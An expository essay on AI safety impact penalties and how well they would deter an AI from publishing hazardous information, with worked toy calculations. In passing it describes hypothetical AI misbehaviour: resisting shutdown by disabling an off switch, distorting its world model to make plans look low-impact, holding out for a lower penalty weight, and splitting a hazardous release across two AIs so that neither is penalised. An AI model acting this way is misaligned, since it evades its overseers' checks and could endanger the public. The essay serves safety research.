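# Impact measures and the release of hazardous information

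## How a small act can do great harm through other people

An impact measure is a penalty that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. Nobody can list everything a powerful system should leave alone, so AI safety researchers have looked for a way to make it leave most things alone by default. Their usual examples are physical, such as a robot that breaks a vase or wrecks a room while crossing it. Hazardous information is a harder test because a system that spreads it may have almost no direct physical effect.

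An AI might work out a method for making a dangerous pathogen and post it online in a single document of a few kilobytes. The document might cause no harm for years, until a stranger who has never dealt with the AI follows the method and kills many people. Similarly, an AI could post a working software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program), and someone else could later use it to attack a hospital network.

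The act in this story changes some bits on a server and produces a little heat. This immediate physical change is the act's footprint, and it is smaller than the footprint of a cleaning robot tipping over a bookcase. The act's consequences, which include whatever other people go on to do with the document, are enormous. We call this kind of act a release, meaning an act that makes hazardous information available to people who did not have it.

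### Reward, penalty and baseline

In reinforcement learning, an AI receives a numerical reward for results and learns to collect as much of it as it can. The reward covers only what the designer thought to include. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for crossing a room, with the reward counting for less the later it arrives. The AI therefore scores best by sprinting and making a huge mess on the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the accidents such systems might cause, proposed a general remedy called an "impact regularizer", which penalises change to the environment so that the AI prefers ways of reaching its goal that disturb little else, or limits the AI to a fixed budget of impact.

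Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a formula:

U = u − μR

Here U is the total the AI tries to maximise, u is its score on the task, R is the size of its impact and μ is a weight. The score u has a ceiling but the impact R does not, because otherwise a large enough success at the task could outweigh any amount of damage.

Most later proposals have the same structure, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They differ in how the designer chooses the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight of the penalty.

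The baseline is the course of events that the AI's act is compared with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Later work mostly uses the similar inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the AI had done nothing from the start. A variant, the stepwise inaction baseline, restarts the comparison at every step from the state the AI has already brought about. A careless choice of baseline can backfire. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an AI penalized for any change to its environment has a reason to resist changes from other sources too, including the actions of other agents. Applied to hazardous information, such a penalty would give the AI a reason to keep its own document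 private and to stop everyone else from publishing theirs.

The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number. It has to ignore many differences because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, everything an AI does or fails to do changes where particles end up, and these changes compound. A designer wants to penalise only important changes, but "important" has no obvious definition in physical terms.

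A designer could set the weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI begins to do useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The designer might lower μ in a million small steps while the AI stays idle, and then with the next step skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

Armstrong and Levinstein also discuss a case that at first looks much like a release. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he eats apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They hold that serving the apricots should still count as low impact, even though it changed the government, because any number of trifles could have swung so close a vote and nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push it. They therefore look for changes that are predictable before the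 act.

That test distinguishes the breakfast from the document. Anyone who understands a method can foresee that publishing it will make misuse more likely, even though nobody can foresee who will misuse it or in which year. Publishing it is therefore a small act with a large, predictable effect on risk. An impact measure that treated it the same as a small act with chaotic effects would leave out the case that matters.

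Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a strict penalty might forbid the AI to say anything useful, because the mere existence of a coherent message from it is strong evidence that somebody turned it on. One solution, which they call an "unsafe output channel", is to exempt the content of the message from the penalty. The penalty still blocks the AI's other routes of influence, so the risk is confined to the message, which they warn can still be very dangerous. If the AI contributes to a disaster only by writing a document, and the document's content is exempt, the penalty does not cover that contribution.

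### Objective and value impact

An impact measure is useful only if it is easier to specify than human values. If designers could write down what people care about, they could put that directly into the reward and would not need the penalty. Much of the research has therefore aimed at measures that do not refer to human values, which raises the question of what such a measure could track.

Alex Turner, who developed one of the best-known impact measures, begins his answer with how events seem to those they happen to. He uses the term "value impact" for a change that matters only to agents with particular goals, and gives two examples. In the first, robots on another planet hoard pebbles and value nothing else. One day all their pebbles turn to obsidian, which is worthless to them. This is a catastrophe for the robots, but a human would hardly care. In the second, people are being tortured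 on a distant planet, which makes humans want to help but doesn't move the robots.

A meteor hitting the Earth, by contrast, matters to humans on Earth and would matter just as much to a pebble-hoarding robot beside them, because the robot could not hoard pebbles if it were destroyed. This is objective impact, a change that matters to agents with almost any goal. "Objective" here means that the event's importance does not depend on what the agent wants, regardless of how much matter moves. Its importance can still depend on where the agent is, so a pebble-hoarder on its own planet loses nothing when the meteor lands. An event can also have both kinds of impact. A promotion brings money, which is useful for nearly any purpose, and perhaps also work that this particular person loves.

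One objection is that an agent that regards all outcomes as equally good would also not care about the meteor. Turner grants this but sets such agents aside as contrived, which seems fair, since they would have no reason to do anything.

Whether a released pathogen counts as an objective impact depends largely on whether "almost any goal" covers the goals of the victims or those of the AI. The impact is clearly objective for the people it kills, because they can no longer pursue any goal. It is probably objective for survivors too, if hospitals, trade and transport break down around them. The answer is much less clear for a machine that cannot fall ill and still has electricity, so a penalty that an AI computes from its own position may be small even when the human loss is vast.

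### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the danger in the document in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A release falls under the second part of this definition, because the document hurts nobody until a reader acts on it. Bostrom adds that such hazards are often subtler than direct physical threats, and that people overlook them for that reason.

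He sorts them partly by the kind of information that is passed on. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without such detail. The idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely showing that something can be done makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it. Idea hazards are harder for an impact measure to handle because they can fit in a sentence, whereas a data hazard is at least a file of some length that a filter might look for.

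Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which the facts are already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to them. Someone who wants to do damage has a huge number of possible methods to search through, and a hint about which are most potent shortens the search. Repeating published information can therefore do harm, which makes it harder to excuse an AI just because others published it first.

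*What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' explainer on Bostrom's paper, corrects two common misreadings of the term. In the most worrying cases, the knowledge mostly harms people other than its holder, though some readers take the term to mean harm to the holder. An information hazard is also a risk, so it exists even if the harm never comes. A paper on a technology that looks dangerous creates an information hazard on the day it appears, though the technology may turn out to be safe. Impact measures must also judge risk in advance, because the AI must receive its penalty, or expect it, before anyone knows whether harm will occur.

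### The publication example

A toy case with numbers makes it possible to compare measures. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow and do not describe any actual pathogen or exploit.

An AI holds a piece of hazardous information and either publishes it now or never does. Once the information is public, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody misuses it. If the AI stays silent, there is a 10% chance each year that other people find the same information and make it public, always at the end of the year. This is called rediscovery.

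If the AI publishes, the chance of a year without misuse is 98%. The chance of 20 years without misuse is 0.98^20, or 66.8%, so the chance of misuse within 20 years is 33.2%.

If the AI never publishes, the calculation has to cover every year in which rediscovery might occur. The chance that others first publish at the end of year k is 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1), and 20 − k years of exposure then remain. Multiplying the risk over each possible period of exposure by the chance of that period, then adding the results, gives a total risk of 19.6%. Most of that comes from the high probability of rediscovery, which reaches about 88% by the end of the twentieth year.

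| | AI publishes now | AI never publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of years, out of 20, in which the information is public | 20 | 11.2 |
| Chance of misuse within 20 years | 33.2% | 19.6% |

The difference is 13.7 percentage points (the unrounded figures are 33.24 and 19.59). If R is this difference, 0.137, and publishing would add 1 to the AI's score on its task, the penalty outweighs the gain only when μ is greater than about 7.3. With any smaller weight, the AI publishes, even though R measures the full harm.

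The example measures only whether misuse happens, not how many people die. It also assumes that defences never improve and that publication has no benefits. However, Convergence Analysis notes in a reply to readers that risky information can still be worth sharing on balance.

### Is objective impact enough?

If an AI publishes hazardous information and a stranger uses it to kill, the question is whether a measure of objective impact produces a penalty that reflects the harm, or whether the designer has to bring in human values. Different proposals count whole futures, lost options, the AI's own gain in power, or harm as people judge it. Lindner and colleagues argue that current deviation measures still need some notion of the value of an impact, because side effects can be good or neutral as well as bad. Hazardous information tests that claim on three points.

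The risk attributed to the same act depends partly on the baseline. Publication adds 33.2 points of risk compared with a world in which the information stays secret forever, but 13.7 points compared with the inaction baseline, in which rediscovery continues without the AI.

Delay also makes the harm hard to detect. On the day of posting, the two worlds differ by only one file. The same difficulty appears in much simpler settings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks two steps later. Comparing the states right after the action misses the breakage. The proposed fix is a rollout, which simulates what happens next from each of the two states, so that the broken vase appears in one and not the other. A conveyor belt is easy to simulate, but a rollout of the publication example has to run for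 years and include the decisions of people the AI knows nothing about.

Those decisions raise the question of attribution. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, says that a full account of an agent's effects, including its interactions with other agents, would need "theories of causality and moral responsibility", which it leaves outside its scope. That omission is acceptable in a grid world, but in the publication example, someone else's free and deliberate choice stands between the document and every death. A measure assigns the AI the full 13.7 points if it counts effects that follow from that choice, and nothing if it doesn't.

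## Comparing whole futures with and without the AI

Some impact measures contain no term for the AI's footprint, which is the best reason to think they would detect a release even if the footprint were small. Armstrong and Levinstein compare two forecasts of the world, one given that the AI was switched on (written X) and one given that it stayed off (¬X). If a pandemic is more likely in the first forecast, the forecasts differ and the AI receives a penalty. The penalty applies whether the AI built a factory to cause the pandemic or posted a file of a few kilobytes.

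It also doesn't matter who acts between the document's release and the deaths. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, point out that a measure of this kind gives the same result whether the AI does something itself or builds a second AI to do it. A stranger who follows the document's instructions is in the same position as that second AI. The comparison uses only conditional probabilities, so nobody has to settle whether the AI or the stranger caused the deaths.

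Armstrong and Levinstein propose several ways to turn the two forecasts into one number. Three of them give quite different results for the publication example.

### Coarse graining

Two complete descriptions of the world, one with the AI running and one without, can never match. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort possible worlds into cells. The designer picks a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds belong to the same cell if every variable on the list has the same value in both. If V_w stands for the values in world w, the penalty is

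R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

In words, R is the largest change in the probability of any single cell.

The variables do not have to be things people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein want so many of them, perhaps billions, that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their values. The designer leaves out variables that are tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but can include the whole country's electricity use, where the AI's share is too small to stand out from normal variation.

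Coarse graining suits the release of hazardous information well because it deliberately discards an action's small direct effects and keeps its large consequences. The posted file is lost in the noise too, but a resulting pandemic would change air traffic, share prices and the lights of cities at night.

The simplest version of the publication example has two cells, "misuse within 20 years" and "no misuse within 20 years". Publishing raises the probability of the first from 19.6% to 33.2% and lowers that of the second by the same amount, so R is the full difference, 0.137.

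The choice of variables still matters. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that expects its actions to shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. In terms of displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that the designer must consider what humans care about when choosing variables. A pandemic would probably affect many variables that nobody chose with disease in mind, but an attack on one hospital network might not affect any.

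### How a long list hides the harm

A calculation that is not in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper shows a second weakness in the formula. Suppose the designer adds variables unrelated to the release, such as the weather in a distant city, and these split each of the two outcomes into N equally likely cells. Every "misuse" cell then has a probability of 0.332/N if the AI publishes and 0.196/N if it stays silent. The largest change in any one cell is 0.137/N, which shrinks as N grows.

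An alternative is the total variation distance, which adds up the changes over all cells c and halves the result:

½ Σ_c |P(c | X) − P(c | ¬X)|

There are N "misuse" cells and N "no misuse" cells, and each changes by 0.137/N, so the distance stays at 0.137 however large N is.

| Unrelated variables added | N | Penalty with the maximum | Total variation distance | Weight μ needed to stop publication, with the maximum |
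|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 7.3 |
| One with 1,000 values | 1,000 | 0.000137 | 0.137 | about 7,300 |
| 30 with two values each | about 1.07 billion | about 0.00000000013 | 0.137 | about 7.9 billion |

The last column assumes, as before, that publishing adds 1 to the AI's score on its task. Thirty coin-flip variables are enough to make the penalty negligible, and Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions. They rely on a long list to make the measure hard to evade, but the list's length also keeps the measure from detecting the harm.

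The maximum can still detect a catastrophe in which the AI forces the world into a single, exactly specified state, because the probability of one cell then rises to nearly 1 and R is large. But a pandemic that a stranger causes by misusing a document can unfold in countless ways, each very improbable, so no single cell changes much. Total variation distance avoids this problem because it equals the largest change in the probability of any *set* of cells, including the set of all futures with misuse.

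This is a fault in one formula, not in the idea of comparing forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein note that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well. An earlier version of the proposal, in Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), summed the differences over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance, or 0.273 in the publication example.

Even the sum leaves out the direction of a change in risk and the severity of the harm. It would penalize the AI as much for a document that lowered the risk of misuse by 13.7 points as for one that raised it by the same amount. Because it adds up only probabilities, a misuse that kills ten people counts as much as an equally likely one that kills ten million.

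### The importance of knowing that the AI was on

Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure does take severity into account. If an AI has a large impact, then knowing whether it was switched on should be unusually important for judging how the future will turn out. They express this with a large collection U of utility functions, which are rules that give every possible future a score, and a large stock F of other facts about the world:

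R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E is the expected score, and the maximum runs over every utility function u′ in U and every selection S of facts from F. U should cover more or less everything that humans may care about, plus extra functions in case the designers have missed something. The designers do not have to decide which function is right.

A utility function that gives 1 to a future without misuse and 0 to a future with it again produces a penalty of 0.137. If another function counts lives, and a misuse would kill a million people, the penalty is about 137,000. This penalty reflects the severity of the misuse, but it also depends on the unit, since a function that counts lives in thousands would give 137 for the same act. The designers must therefore put all the functions on a common scale before the weight μ means anything.

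The choice of facts makes the measure stricter than it first appears. Let S be the fact that nobody else will find the information for 20 years. Given that fact, the risk of misuse is 33.2% if the AI publishes and zero if it doesn't, so the penalty rises from 0.137 to 0.332. If S is instead the fact that a capable group is waiting for exactly this document, the penalty might approach 1.

However, a large enough stock of facts would probably include some odd circumstance in which even a cake recipe leads to disaster. Every message would then receive close to the maximum penalty. Arbital's article *Low impact* describes this as a general way for impact measures to fail, because once every action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another.

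Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest checking whether the fact that the AI is on stands out as especially informative compared with other facts. This test would be somewhat less strict, but it might allow a release in a dangerous world. For example, if the outbreak of a war would change the expected number of deaths far more than publication would, publication would not stand out.

### Undetectability

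The third measure begins with an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London of whom no record remains. Such a person very likely had little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to the AI. They take a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years from now, and consider how well an ideal reasoner with access to that slice could tell whether the AI had ever been on:

R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

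Here g is an event in the slice, b is background knowledge from before the AI was switched on, P is the ideal reasoner's probability, and E′ is the AI's estimate of what that reasoner would conclude.

An ideal reasoner with the whole slice might always detect the AI, however careful the AI had been. The paper therefore adds a graded version, in which the reasoner receives random samples of the slice. The measure is the smallest share of the data at which the evidence reaches about ten to one. A smaller share means a larger impact, so a designer would have to reverse the scale before subtracting the measure as a penalty.

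Hazardous and harmless documents both leave copies, dates and quotations behind. If people copy a recipe as often as a method for making a pathogen, the two are about equally easy to detect, so the AI receives about the same penalty for releasing either, and it could receive a larger one for releasing a popular song.

The harm itself adds little evidence that the AI was on. If the publication example is extended to 50 years, the chance of misuse is 63.6% if the AI publishes and 54.6% if it does not. The two are close because others have had so long to rediscover the information. Someone in the future who learned only that misuse had occurred would have evidence of just 1.16 to one that the AI was on, far short of ten to one. People could tell from the dated copies that the AI was on long before they could tell from the deaths. So an AI under this penalty might prefer passing a dangerous method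 to one discreet person over publishing a harmless article.

### Exempting the message

Useful answers are most obviously a problem for undetectability, but they are a problem for the other two measures as well. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. This is why they propose an "unsafe output channel", which exempts the message's content.

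To make this work, the designers install a backup system that types random characters if the AI stays off. There is then a minute but real chance that the AI's exact message O appears without the AI. The penalty compares only worlds in which O appears:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

Now let O be the hazardous document. The chance of misuse within 20 years is 33.2% both in the world where the AI wrote it and in the world where the backup system typed it by accident, because readers can do the same things with it in either world. The difference is zero, and it would still be zero with a sum in place of the maximum.

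The exemption therefore removes the effect that a penalty on releases has to capture. Both worlds contain the document, so the effects of its content cancel out, and the AI is penalized only for its other routes of influence. *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* (Armstrong, 2013), an earlier account of the same scheme, acknowledges this and calls the result mainly a "no back channels for action" AI, not a reduced-impact AI as such.

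He also considered reducing the penalty on the channel instead of exempting it fully. If the effects of the AI's message were penalized at a tenth of the usual rate, the penalty for publication would be 0.0137, and the designer would need a weight above 73 to prevent it. Penalties for useful messages with large effects would fall by the same factor, so the reduction would not help distinguish those messages from hazardous ones.

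Restricting the AI to a narrow output channel is a more promising precaution. In Armstrong's example, the AI can send only the coordinates for aiming a laser, and one commenter on the post suggested a single yes-or-no answer. One bit is too little to convey a method for making a pathogen, but it can confirm that a certain approach would work, and for an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, that may be all a capable reader needs.

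Commenters on Armstrong's 2012 post found the same gap in a different way. One described an AI in a sealed computer that is penalized only for changes outside the box during the next hour. The operators destroy everything except the answer and read it after the hour ends. The commenter conceded that the answer then has a large effect, which the AI has no incentive to limit. Another was fairly comfortable with this type of design but would switch it on only if access were limited to a few trusted people, because the danger now came from whoever received the answers.

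### Conditioning on a later announcement

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest two ways to narrow the exemption. The first is to put a substitute author in the box, such as a chatbot or a human, who writes the message if the AI stays off. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI was on. But the penalty now pushes the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly. That would discourage it from releasing hazardous information that the substitute could not have written, but also from giving any other answer better than the substitute's.

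The second idea is to compare worlds that share a later success. Suppose the designers want stock market advice, and will make an announcement, A, that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's advice was followed by A with the world in which random advice was lucky and was also followed by A. This is safe only if random advice has a realistic chance of succeeding. In one version, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand and the designers announce success if it beats all the others, so a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand.

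Comparing whole futures works better for some releases. If the AI hides a hazardous method in its stock advice, only one of the two worlds contains the method. As long as the announcement has no bearing on misuse, the two forecasts again differ by 0.137 in total variation distance, so the measure penalizes the release.

The protection fails when the successful result is itself hazardous. A research team might ask for a breakthrough in virology and announce success once others have confirmed the published result. If that result is dangerous, it is public in both worlds, so its consequences cancel out, as they did with the exempted message.

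### Two AIs and an asteroid

Armstrong and Levinstein's last method for getting useful work from low-impact AIs is to divide the task between two of them. In their example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser could deflect it if somebody knew where to aim. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. The designers therefore ask one AI for the x-coordinate and a second for the y-coordinate, and build each to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses whatever x-coordinate the first AI gives, so giving the correct one has a low impact. The same is true of the second AI and the y-coordinate. Both therefore answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid.

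The designers intend this as a way to get one large benefit out of two small acts, but it works equally well for harm. Suppose a hazardous method consists of two documents, each useless without the other, and two AIs hold one each. If each AI assumes that the other document will stay unpublished, each computes a penalty of zero for publishing its own, even though publishing both adds the full 13.7 points of risk.

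An AI with accurate beliefs would do better, though not by much for the first part. One objection to *High impact from low impact*, the 2015 post that introduced the asteroid example, was that the first AI must allow some chance that the correct y-coordinate will arrive by another channel. If an AI puts the chance that the missing half becomes public at 5%, and its own half does not speed up rediscovery, its penalty is 5% of 0.137, or about 0.007. The AI that publishes second faces the full 0.137. The measure puts nearly all the penalty on the last part, but only if the last AI knows about the first document and understands that the two fit together.

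In the asteroid example, the designers create this ignorance deliberately and have to maintain it. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that two mobile robots might notice each other, after which their behaviour becomes undefined. With hazardous information, the ignorance can arise without planning, because separate AIs may work for people who have never heard of each other.

The paper lists the combined effect of many low-impact AIs among its known issues and suggests making each AI indifferent to what the others do. Indifference removes a motive for deliberate cooperation, but it does not stop harmless parts from combining, because the two AIs in the asteroid example are already indifferent to each other's worlds. *High impact from low impact continued* describes a more hostile possibility, which it calls a critical flaw. The first AI could build a robot that behaves well if the second AI is off,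 which is the only case the penalty covers, and does something else if the second AI is on.

### Setting the weight

This affects whether a designer can find a workable value of μ. The AI in the publication example might have a third option, a harmless report that scores 0.8 on its task and has an impact of 0.02. Publishing the hazardous document still scores 1 and has an impact of 0.137. With μ below about 1.7, the AI publishes the document. Between 1.7 and 40 it writes the report, and above 40 it does nothing. A designer who lowers μ gradually from a high value would have a wide range in which to stop before the AI publishes the document.

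Whether a safe range of μ exists depends on the measure. If the AI's message is exempt, both options have an impact of zero, and the AI publishes the document at any μ because the document scores higher. Tuning μ also fails under undetectability if the two texts leave equal traces, because the AI either does nothing or picks the dangerous one. Armstrong and Levinstein regard this as the central failure of tuning. When any visible act by the AI has large effects, there may be no safe value of μ between those that make it do nothing and those that allow dangerous acts.

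The penalty also depends on the AI's own beliefs. If the AI put the yearly chance of misuse at 0.2% when the true figure was 2%, its estimate of R would fall to 0.017, and the weight needed to keep it from publishing (with silence as the only alternative) would rise from 7.3 to about 58. Naiff and Goel add that an AI has an incentive to alter its own model of the world so that its plans look low-impact. Its predictions of what strangers will do with a document are probably among the easiest parts of that model to distort, because the designers can hardly check them.

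A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post suggested that an AI might refuse to act until the designers had lowered the weight enough to leave it almost unrestricted. Armstrong replied that designers could prevent this bargaining.

Even an AI that does not bargain can mislead its designers. Naiff and Goel note that people may fail to foresee long-term effects that the AI knows about, and so misjudge which weights are safe. In the publication example, a designer who set μ too low and then watched for a year would have a 98% chance of seeing no misuse.

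## Penalising the loss of options

A designer who compares whole futures has to choose which variables to compare. Another family of impact measures is based on what the AI could still do after it acts. On this view, a broken vase is bad because nobody can put flowers in it any more, and the measure covers the vase even if the designer never thought about vases.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that people may want the AI to do other jobs in the same place later. If it breaks the vase today, it will fail at every later job that involves the vase. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from designers who give an AI a flawed reward, watch it go wrong, correct the reward and try again. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, it does little damage because the next correction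 fixes the problem, but if it wrecks expensive machinery, it also damages its ability to pursue the correct goal, whatever that turns out to be. An AI that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

A pandemic would destroy a huge number of options, so this approach looks promising for hazardous information. But it is hard to make the penalty reflect that loss when the AI is deciding whether to publish.

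### Three ways to count options

*Relative reachability* counts the states of the world that the AI can still bring about. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the AI needs to get from x to y under plan π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and one the AI can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, R is the AI's best chance of ever reaching y.

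Earlier penalties looked only at whether the AI could get back to one particular state, such as the starting state. Such a penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability averages over all states instead. If x is the actual state and b the baseline state, the penalty is

d = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

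where S is the set of all states. This is the average loss of reachability. The zero inside the bracket removes any gains, so a state that has become easier to reach cannot make up for one that has become harder to reach.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with test goals. The designer supplies a set of reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the AI would collect under test goal i if it took act a in state s and from then on pursued that goal as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues then define

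PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the AI's actual task, and λ has the role that μ had in earlier formulas. Dividing by SCALE stops the result from depending on the units of the test goals.

The absolute value means that gains count as well as losses, which seems odd at first, since nobody minds an AI becoming better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues have shutdown in mind. If the designers are about to switch the AI off, hiding somewhere in the factory improves its prospects for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would leave it free to hide. (A later version penalises only the AI's gain in power to pursue its own goal.)

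The *future-task reward* is a bonus for staying useful. In its simple form, the AI receives

r_aux = β D Σ_i F(i) V_i(s), with V_i(s) = E[γ^(N_i)]

F(i) is the probability that people will next want task i, N_i is the number of steps the AI would need to complete it, and β sets the size of the bonus. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

This simple bonus has a bad side effect. If a person is eating, the AI has a reason to take the food away, because some future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that does nothing while the real AI works on its current task. Both then attempt the same future task, and the AI earns the bonus only once both have finished:

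V_i = E[γ^max(N_i, N′_i)]

N′_i is the number of steps the reference agent needs. The person would have eaten the food anyway, so the reference agent cannot complete tasks that need the food, and the AI gains nothing by taking it. In a deterministic environment, the AI has the same incentives as under relative reachability, and it earns nothing for adding options.

### The publication example

To apply these measures to the publication example, suppose there are ten goals, each worth 1 if the AI achieves it, and none of which concerns the document. Misuse would make five of them permanently impossible to achieve, perhaps because they depend on working hospitals. We ignore discounting and assume for now that the AI can do nothing to prevent misuse.

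If the AI could complete any goal at once, publishing would cause no loss on the day of release, because all ten goals would still be within reach. If each goal takes a year, the five vulnerable ones each have a 2% chance of failing if the AI publishes and no chance of failing if it stays silent, because rediscovery comes at the end of the first year at the earliest. The average loss over the ten goals is 0.01. If each goal takes 20 years, the AI's chance of achieving a vulnerable one is 13.7 percentage points lower if it publishes than if it stays silent, and the average loss is 0.068.

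| | Day of release, goals take no time | Day of release, goals take one year | Day of release, goals take 20 years | After misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility preservation | 0 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Future-task reward (bonus lost) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes goals that take no time to achieve and an inaction baseline in which nobody has misused the information yet. Attainable utility preservation gives a penalty of zero in this column because its stepwise inaction baseline already includes the misuse by then. It can penalise the release only at the step when the AI publishes the information.

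A penalty of 0.5 after misuse affects the decision to publish only if the AI expects to be running when the misuse happens and gives weight to penalties that far ahead. An AI whose task ends on the day it publishes would never receive the penalty.

The future-task figure for 20-year goals is lower than the others because both agents must succeed and the formula treats their luck as independent. For a vulnerable goal, the chance that both succeed is 64.7% if the AI stays silent and 53.7% if it publishes. Krakovna and colleagues regard randomness as an unsolved problem for their method. They would prefer to compare the agents under the same random events, but are unsure how anyone could do that outside a simulation.

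All these penalties are small. If publishing adds 1 to the AI's score, the weight λ must exceed 100 to prevent it when goals take a year. When they take 20 years, the threshold is between 13 and 18. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 in their experiments. With λ above 1, their agent never finished its task by reaching the goal square. Finishing ended the episode and made every test goal unattainable, so PENALTY equalled SCALE and the agent scored 1 − λ. The toy numbers don't transfer directly to those experiments, but a designer who tuned λ on ordinary tasks would be unlikely to choose a value near 13.

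### A release adds options before it removes any

A penalty on lost options is zero whenever every state is at least as easy to reach as it was in the baseline. On the day hazardous information is released, readers can do something they couldn't do before, and nobody has yet lost an option such as going to a hospital.

The measures do not count the readers' new options either. Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because both measure only what the AI can attain. Publishing the document gives readers new abilities but hardly changes what the AI can do, since the AI already had the document.

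Publishing causes one loss on the first day, because the AI cannot make a public document secret again. If the list of states records whether the document is public, publishing puts every state in which it is secret out of reach. If those states make up half the list, and the AI could otherwise have reached them all, the penalty is immediately 0.5. But a cake recipe is just as hard to withdraw, and publishing it would incur the same penalty if the list recorded recipes in the same way. The penalty would therefore give the AI a reason to publish less of everything, but no special reason to hold back the dangerous document.

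*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests giving more weight to the states people care about most. A designer could then distinguish releasing a pathogen method from releasing a recipe by giving the secrecy of the first a large weight and the secrecy of the second almost none. But the weights would have to come from human feedback, so the measure would no longer be independent of human values.

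### A capable AI loses less

Attainable utility preservation assumes that after the act, the AI pursues each test goal as well as it can. Turner and colleagues show how this assumption can hide a large effect. In their example, an AI will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only test goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on. If the AI disables the switch at once, the test goal's value is 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing for one step, the value is γ/(1 − γ), because an AI pursuing that goal would disable the switch at the next step. With the paper's γ of 0.996, these values are 250 and 249. The penalty is therefore 1 before scaling, although the AI is really choosing between a value of 250 and being shut down.

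The same thing happens with a test goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the document is public. Publishing now is worth 250, and waiting is worth 249 because an AI with that goal would publish one step later. Publishing counts as a tiny change under the measure because the AI could have done it at any time.

The assumption also shrinks the losses in the table, which were calculated as if the AI couldn't prevent misuse. A capable AI with a 20-year goal that depended on hospitals would try to protect them, perhaps by helping to develop a vaccine or by watching for people who were trying the method. If it could reduce the yearly chance of misuse from 2% to 0.1%, publication would raise the 20-year risk by 0.9 percentage points instead of 13.7. Relative reachability makes the same assumption, so its penalty would fall from 0.068 to about 0.004, and the weight needed to prevent publication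 would rise from about 15 to about 230.

The AI might never do any of this protective work, because its actual reward is for something else. Yet the penalty still falls as the AI becomes better able to prevent misuse. This is a serious fault in a safety measure, since designers most need to restrain the most capable systems.

Turner and colleagues address this with a rollout in which the AI acts, does nothing for a while, and then starts on the test goal. The AI cannot prevent misuse that occurs while it is idle, so the loss counts in full. Their rollouts ran only to the ninth time step, which is far too short for the publication example.

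### Harmless publications

A long rollout creates a different problem, because attainable utility preservation then also counts the AI's gains from publishing in full. Without a long rollout, those gains barely count, since the AI could always publish one step later.

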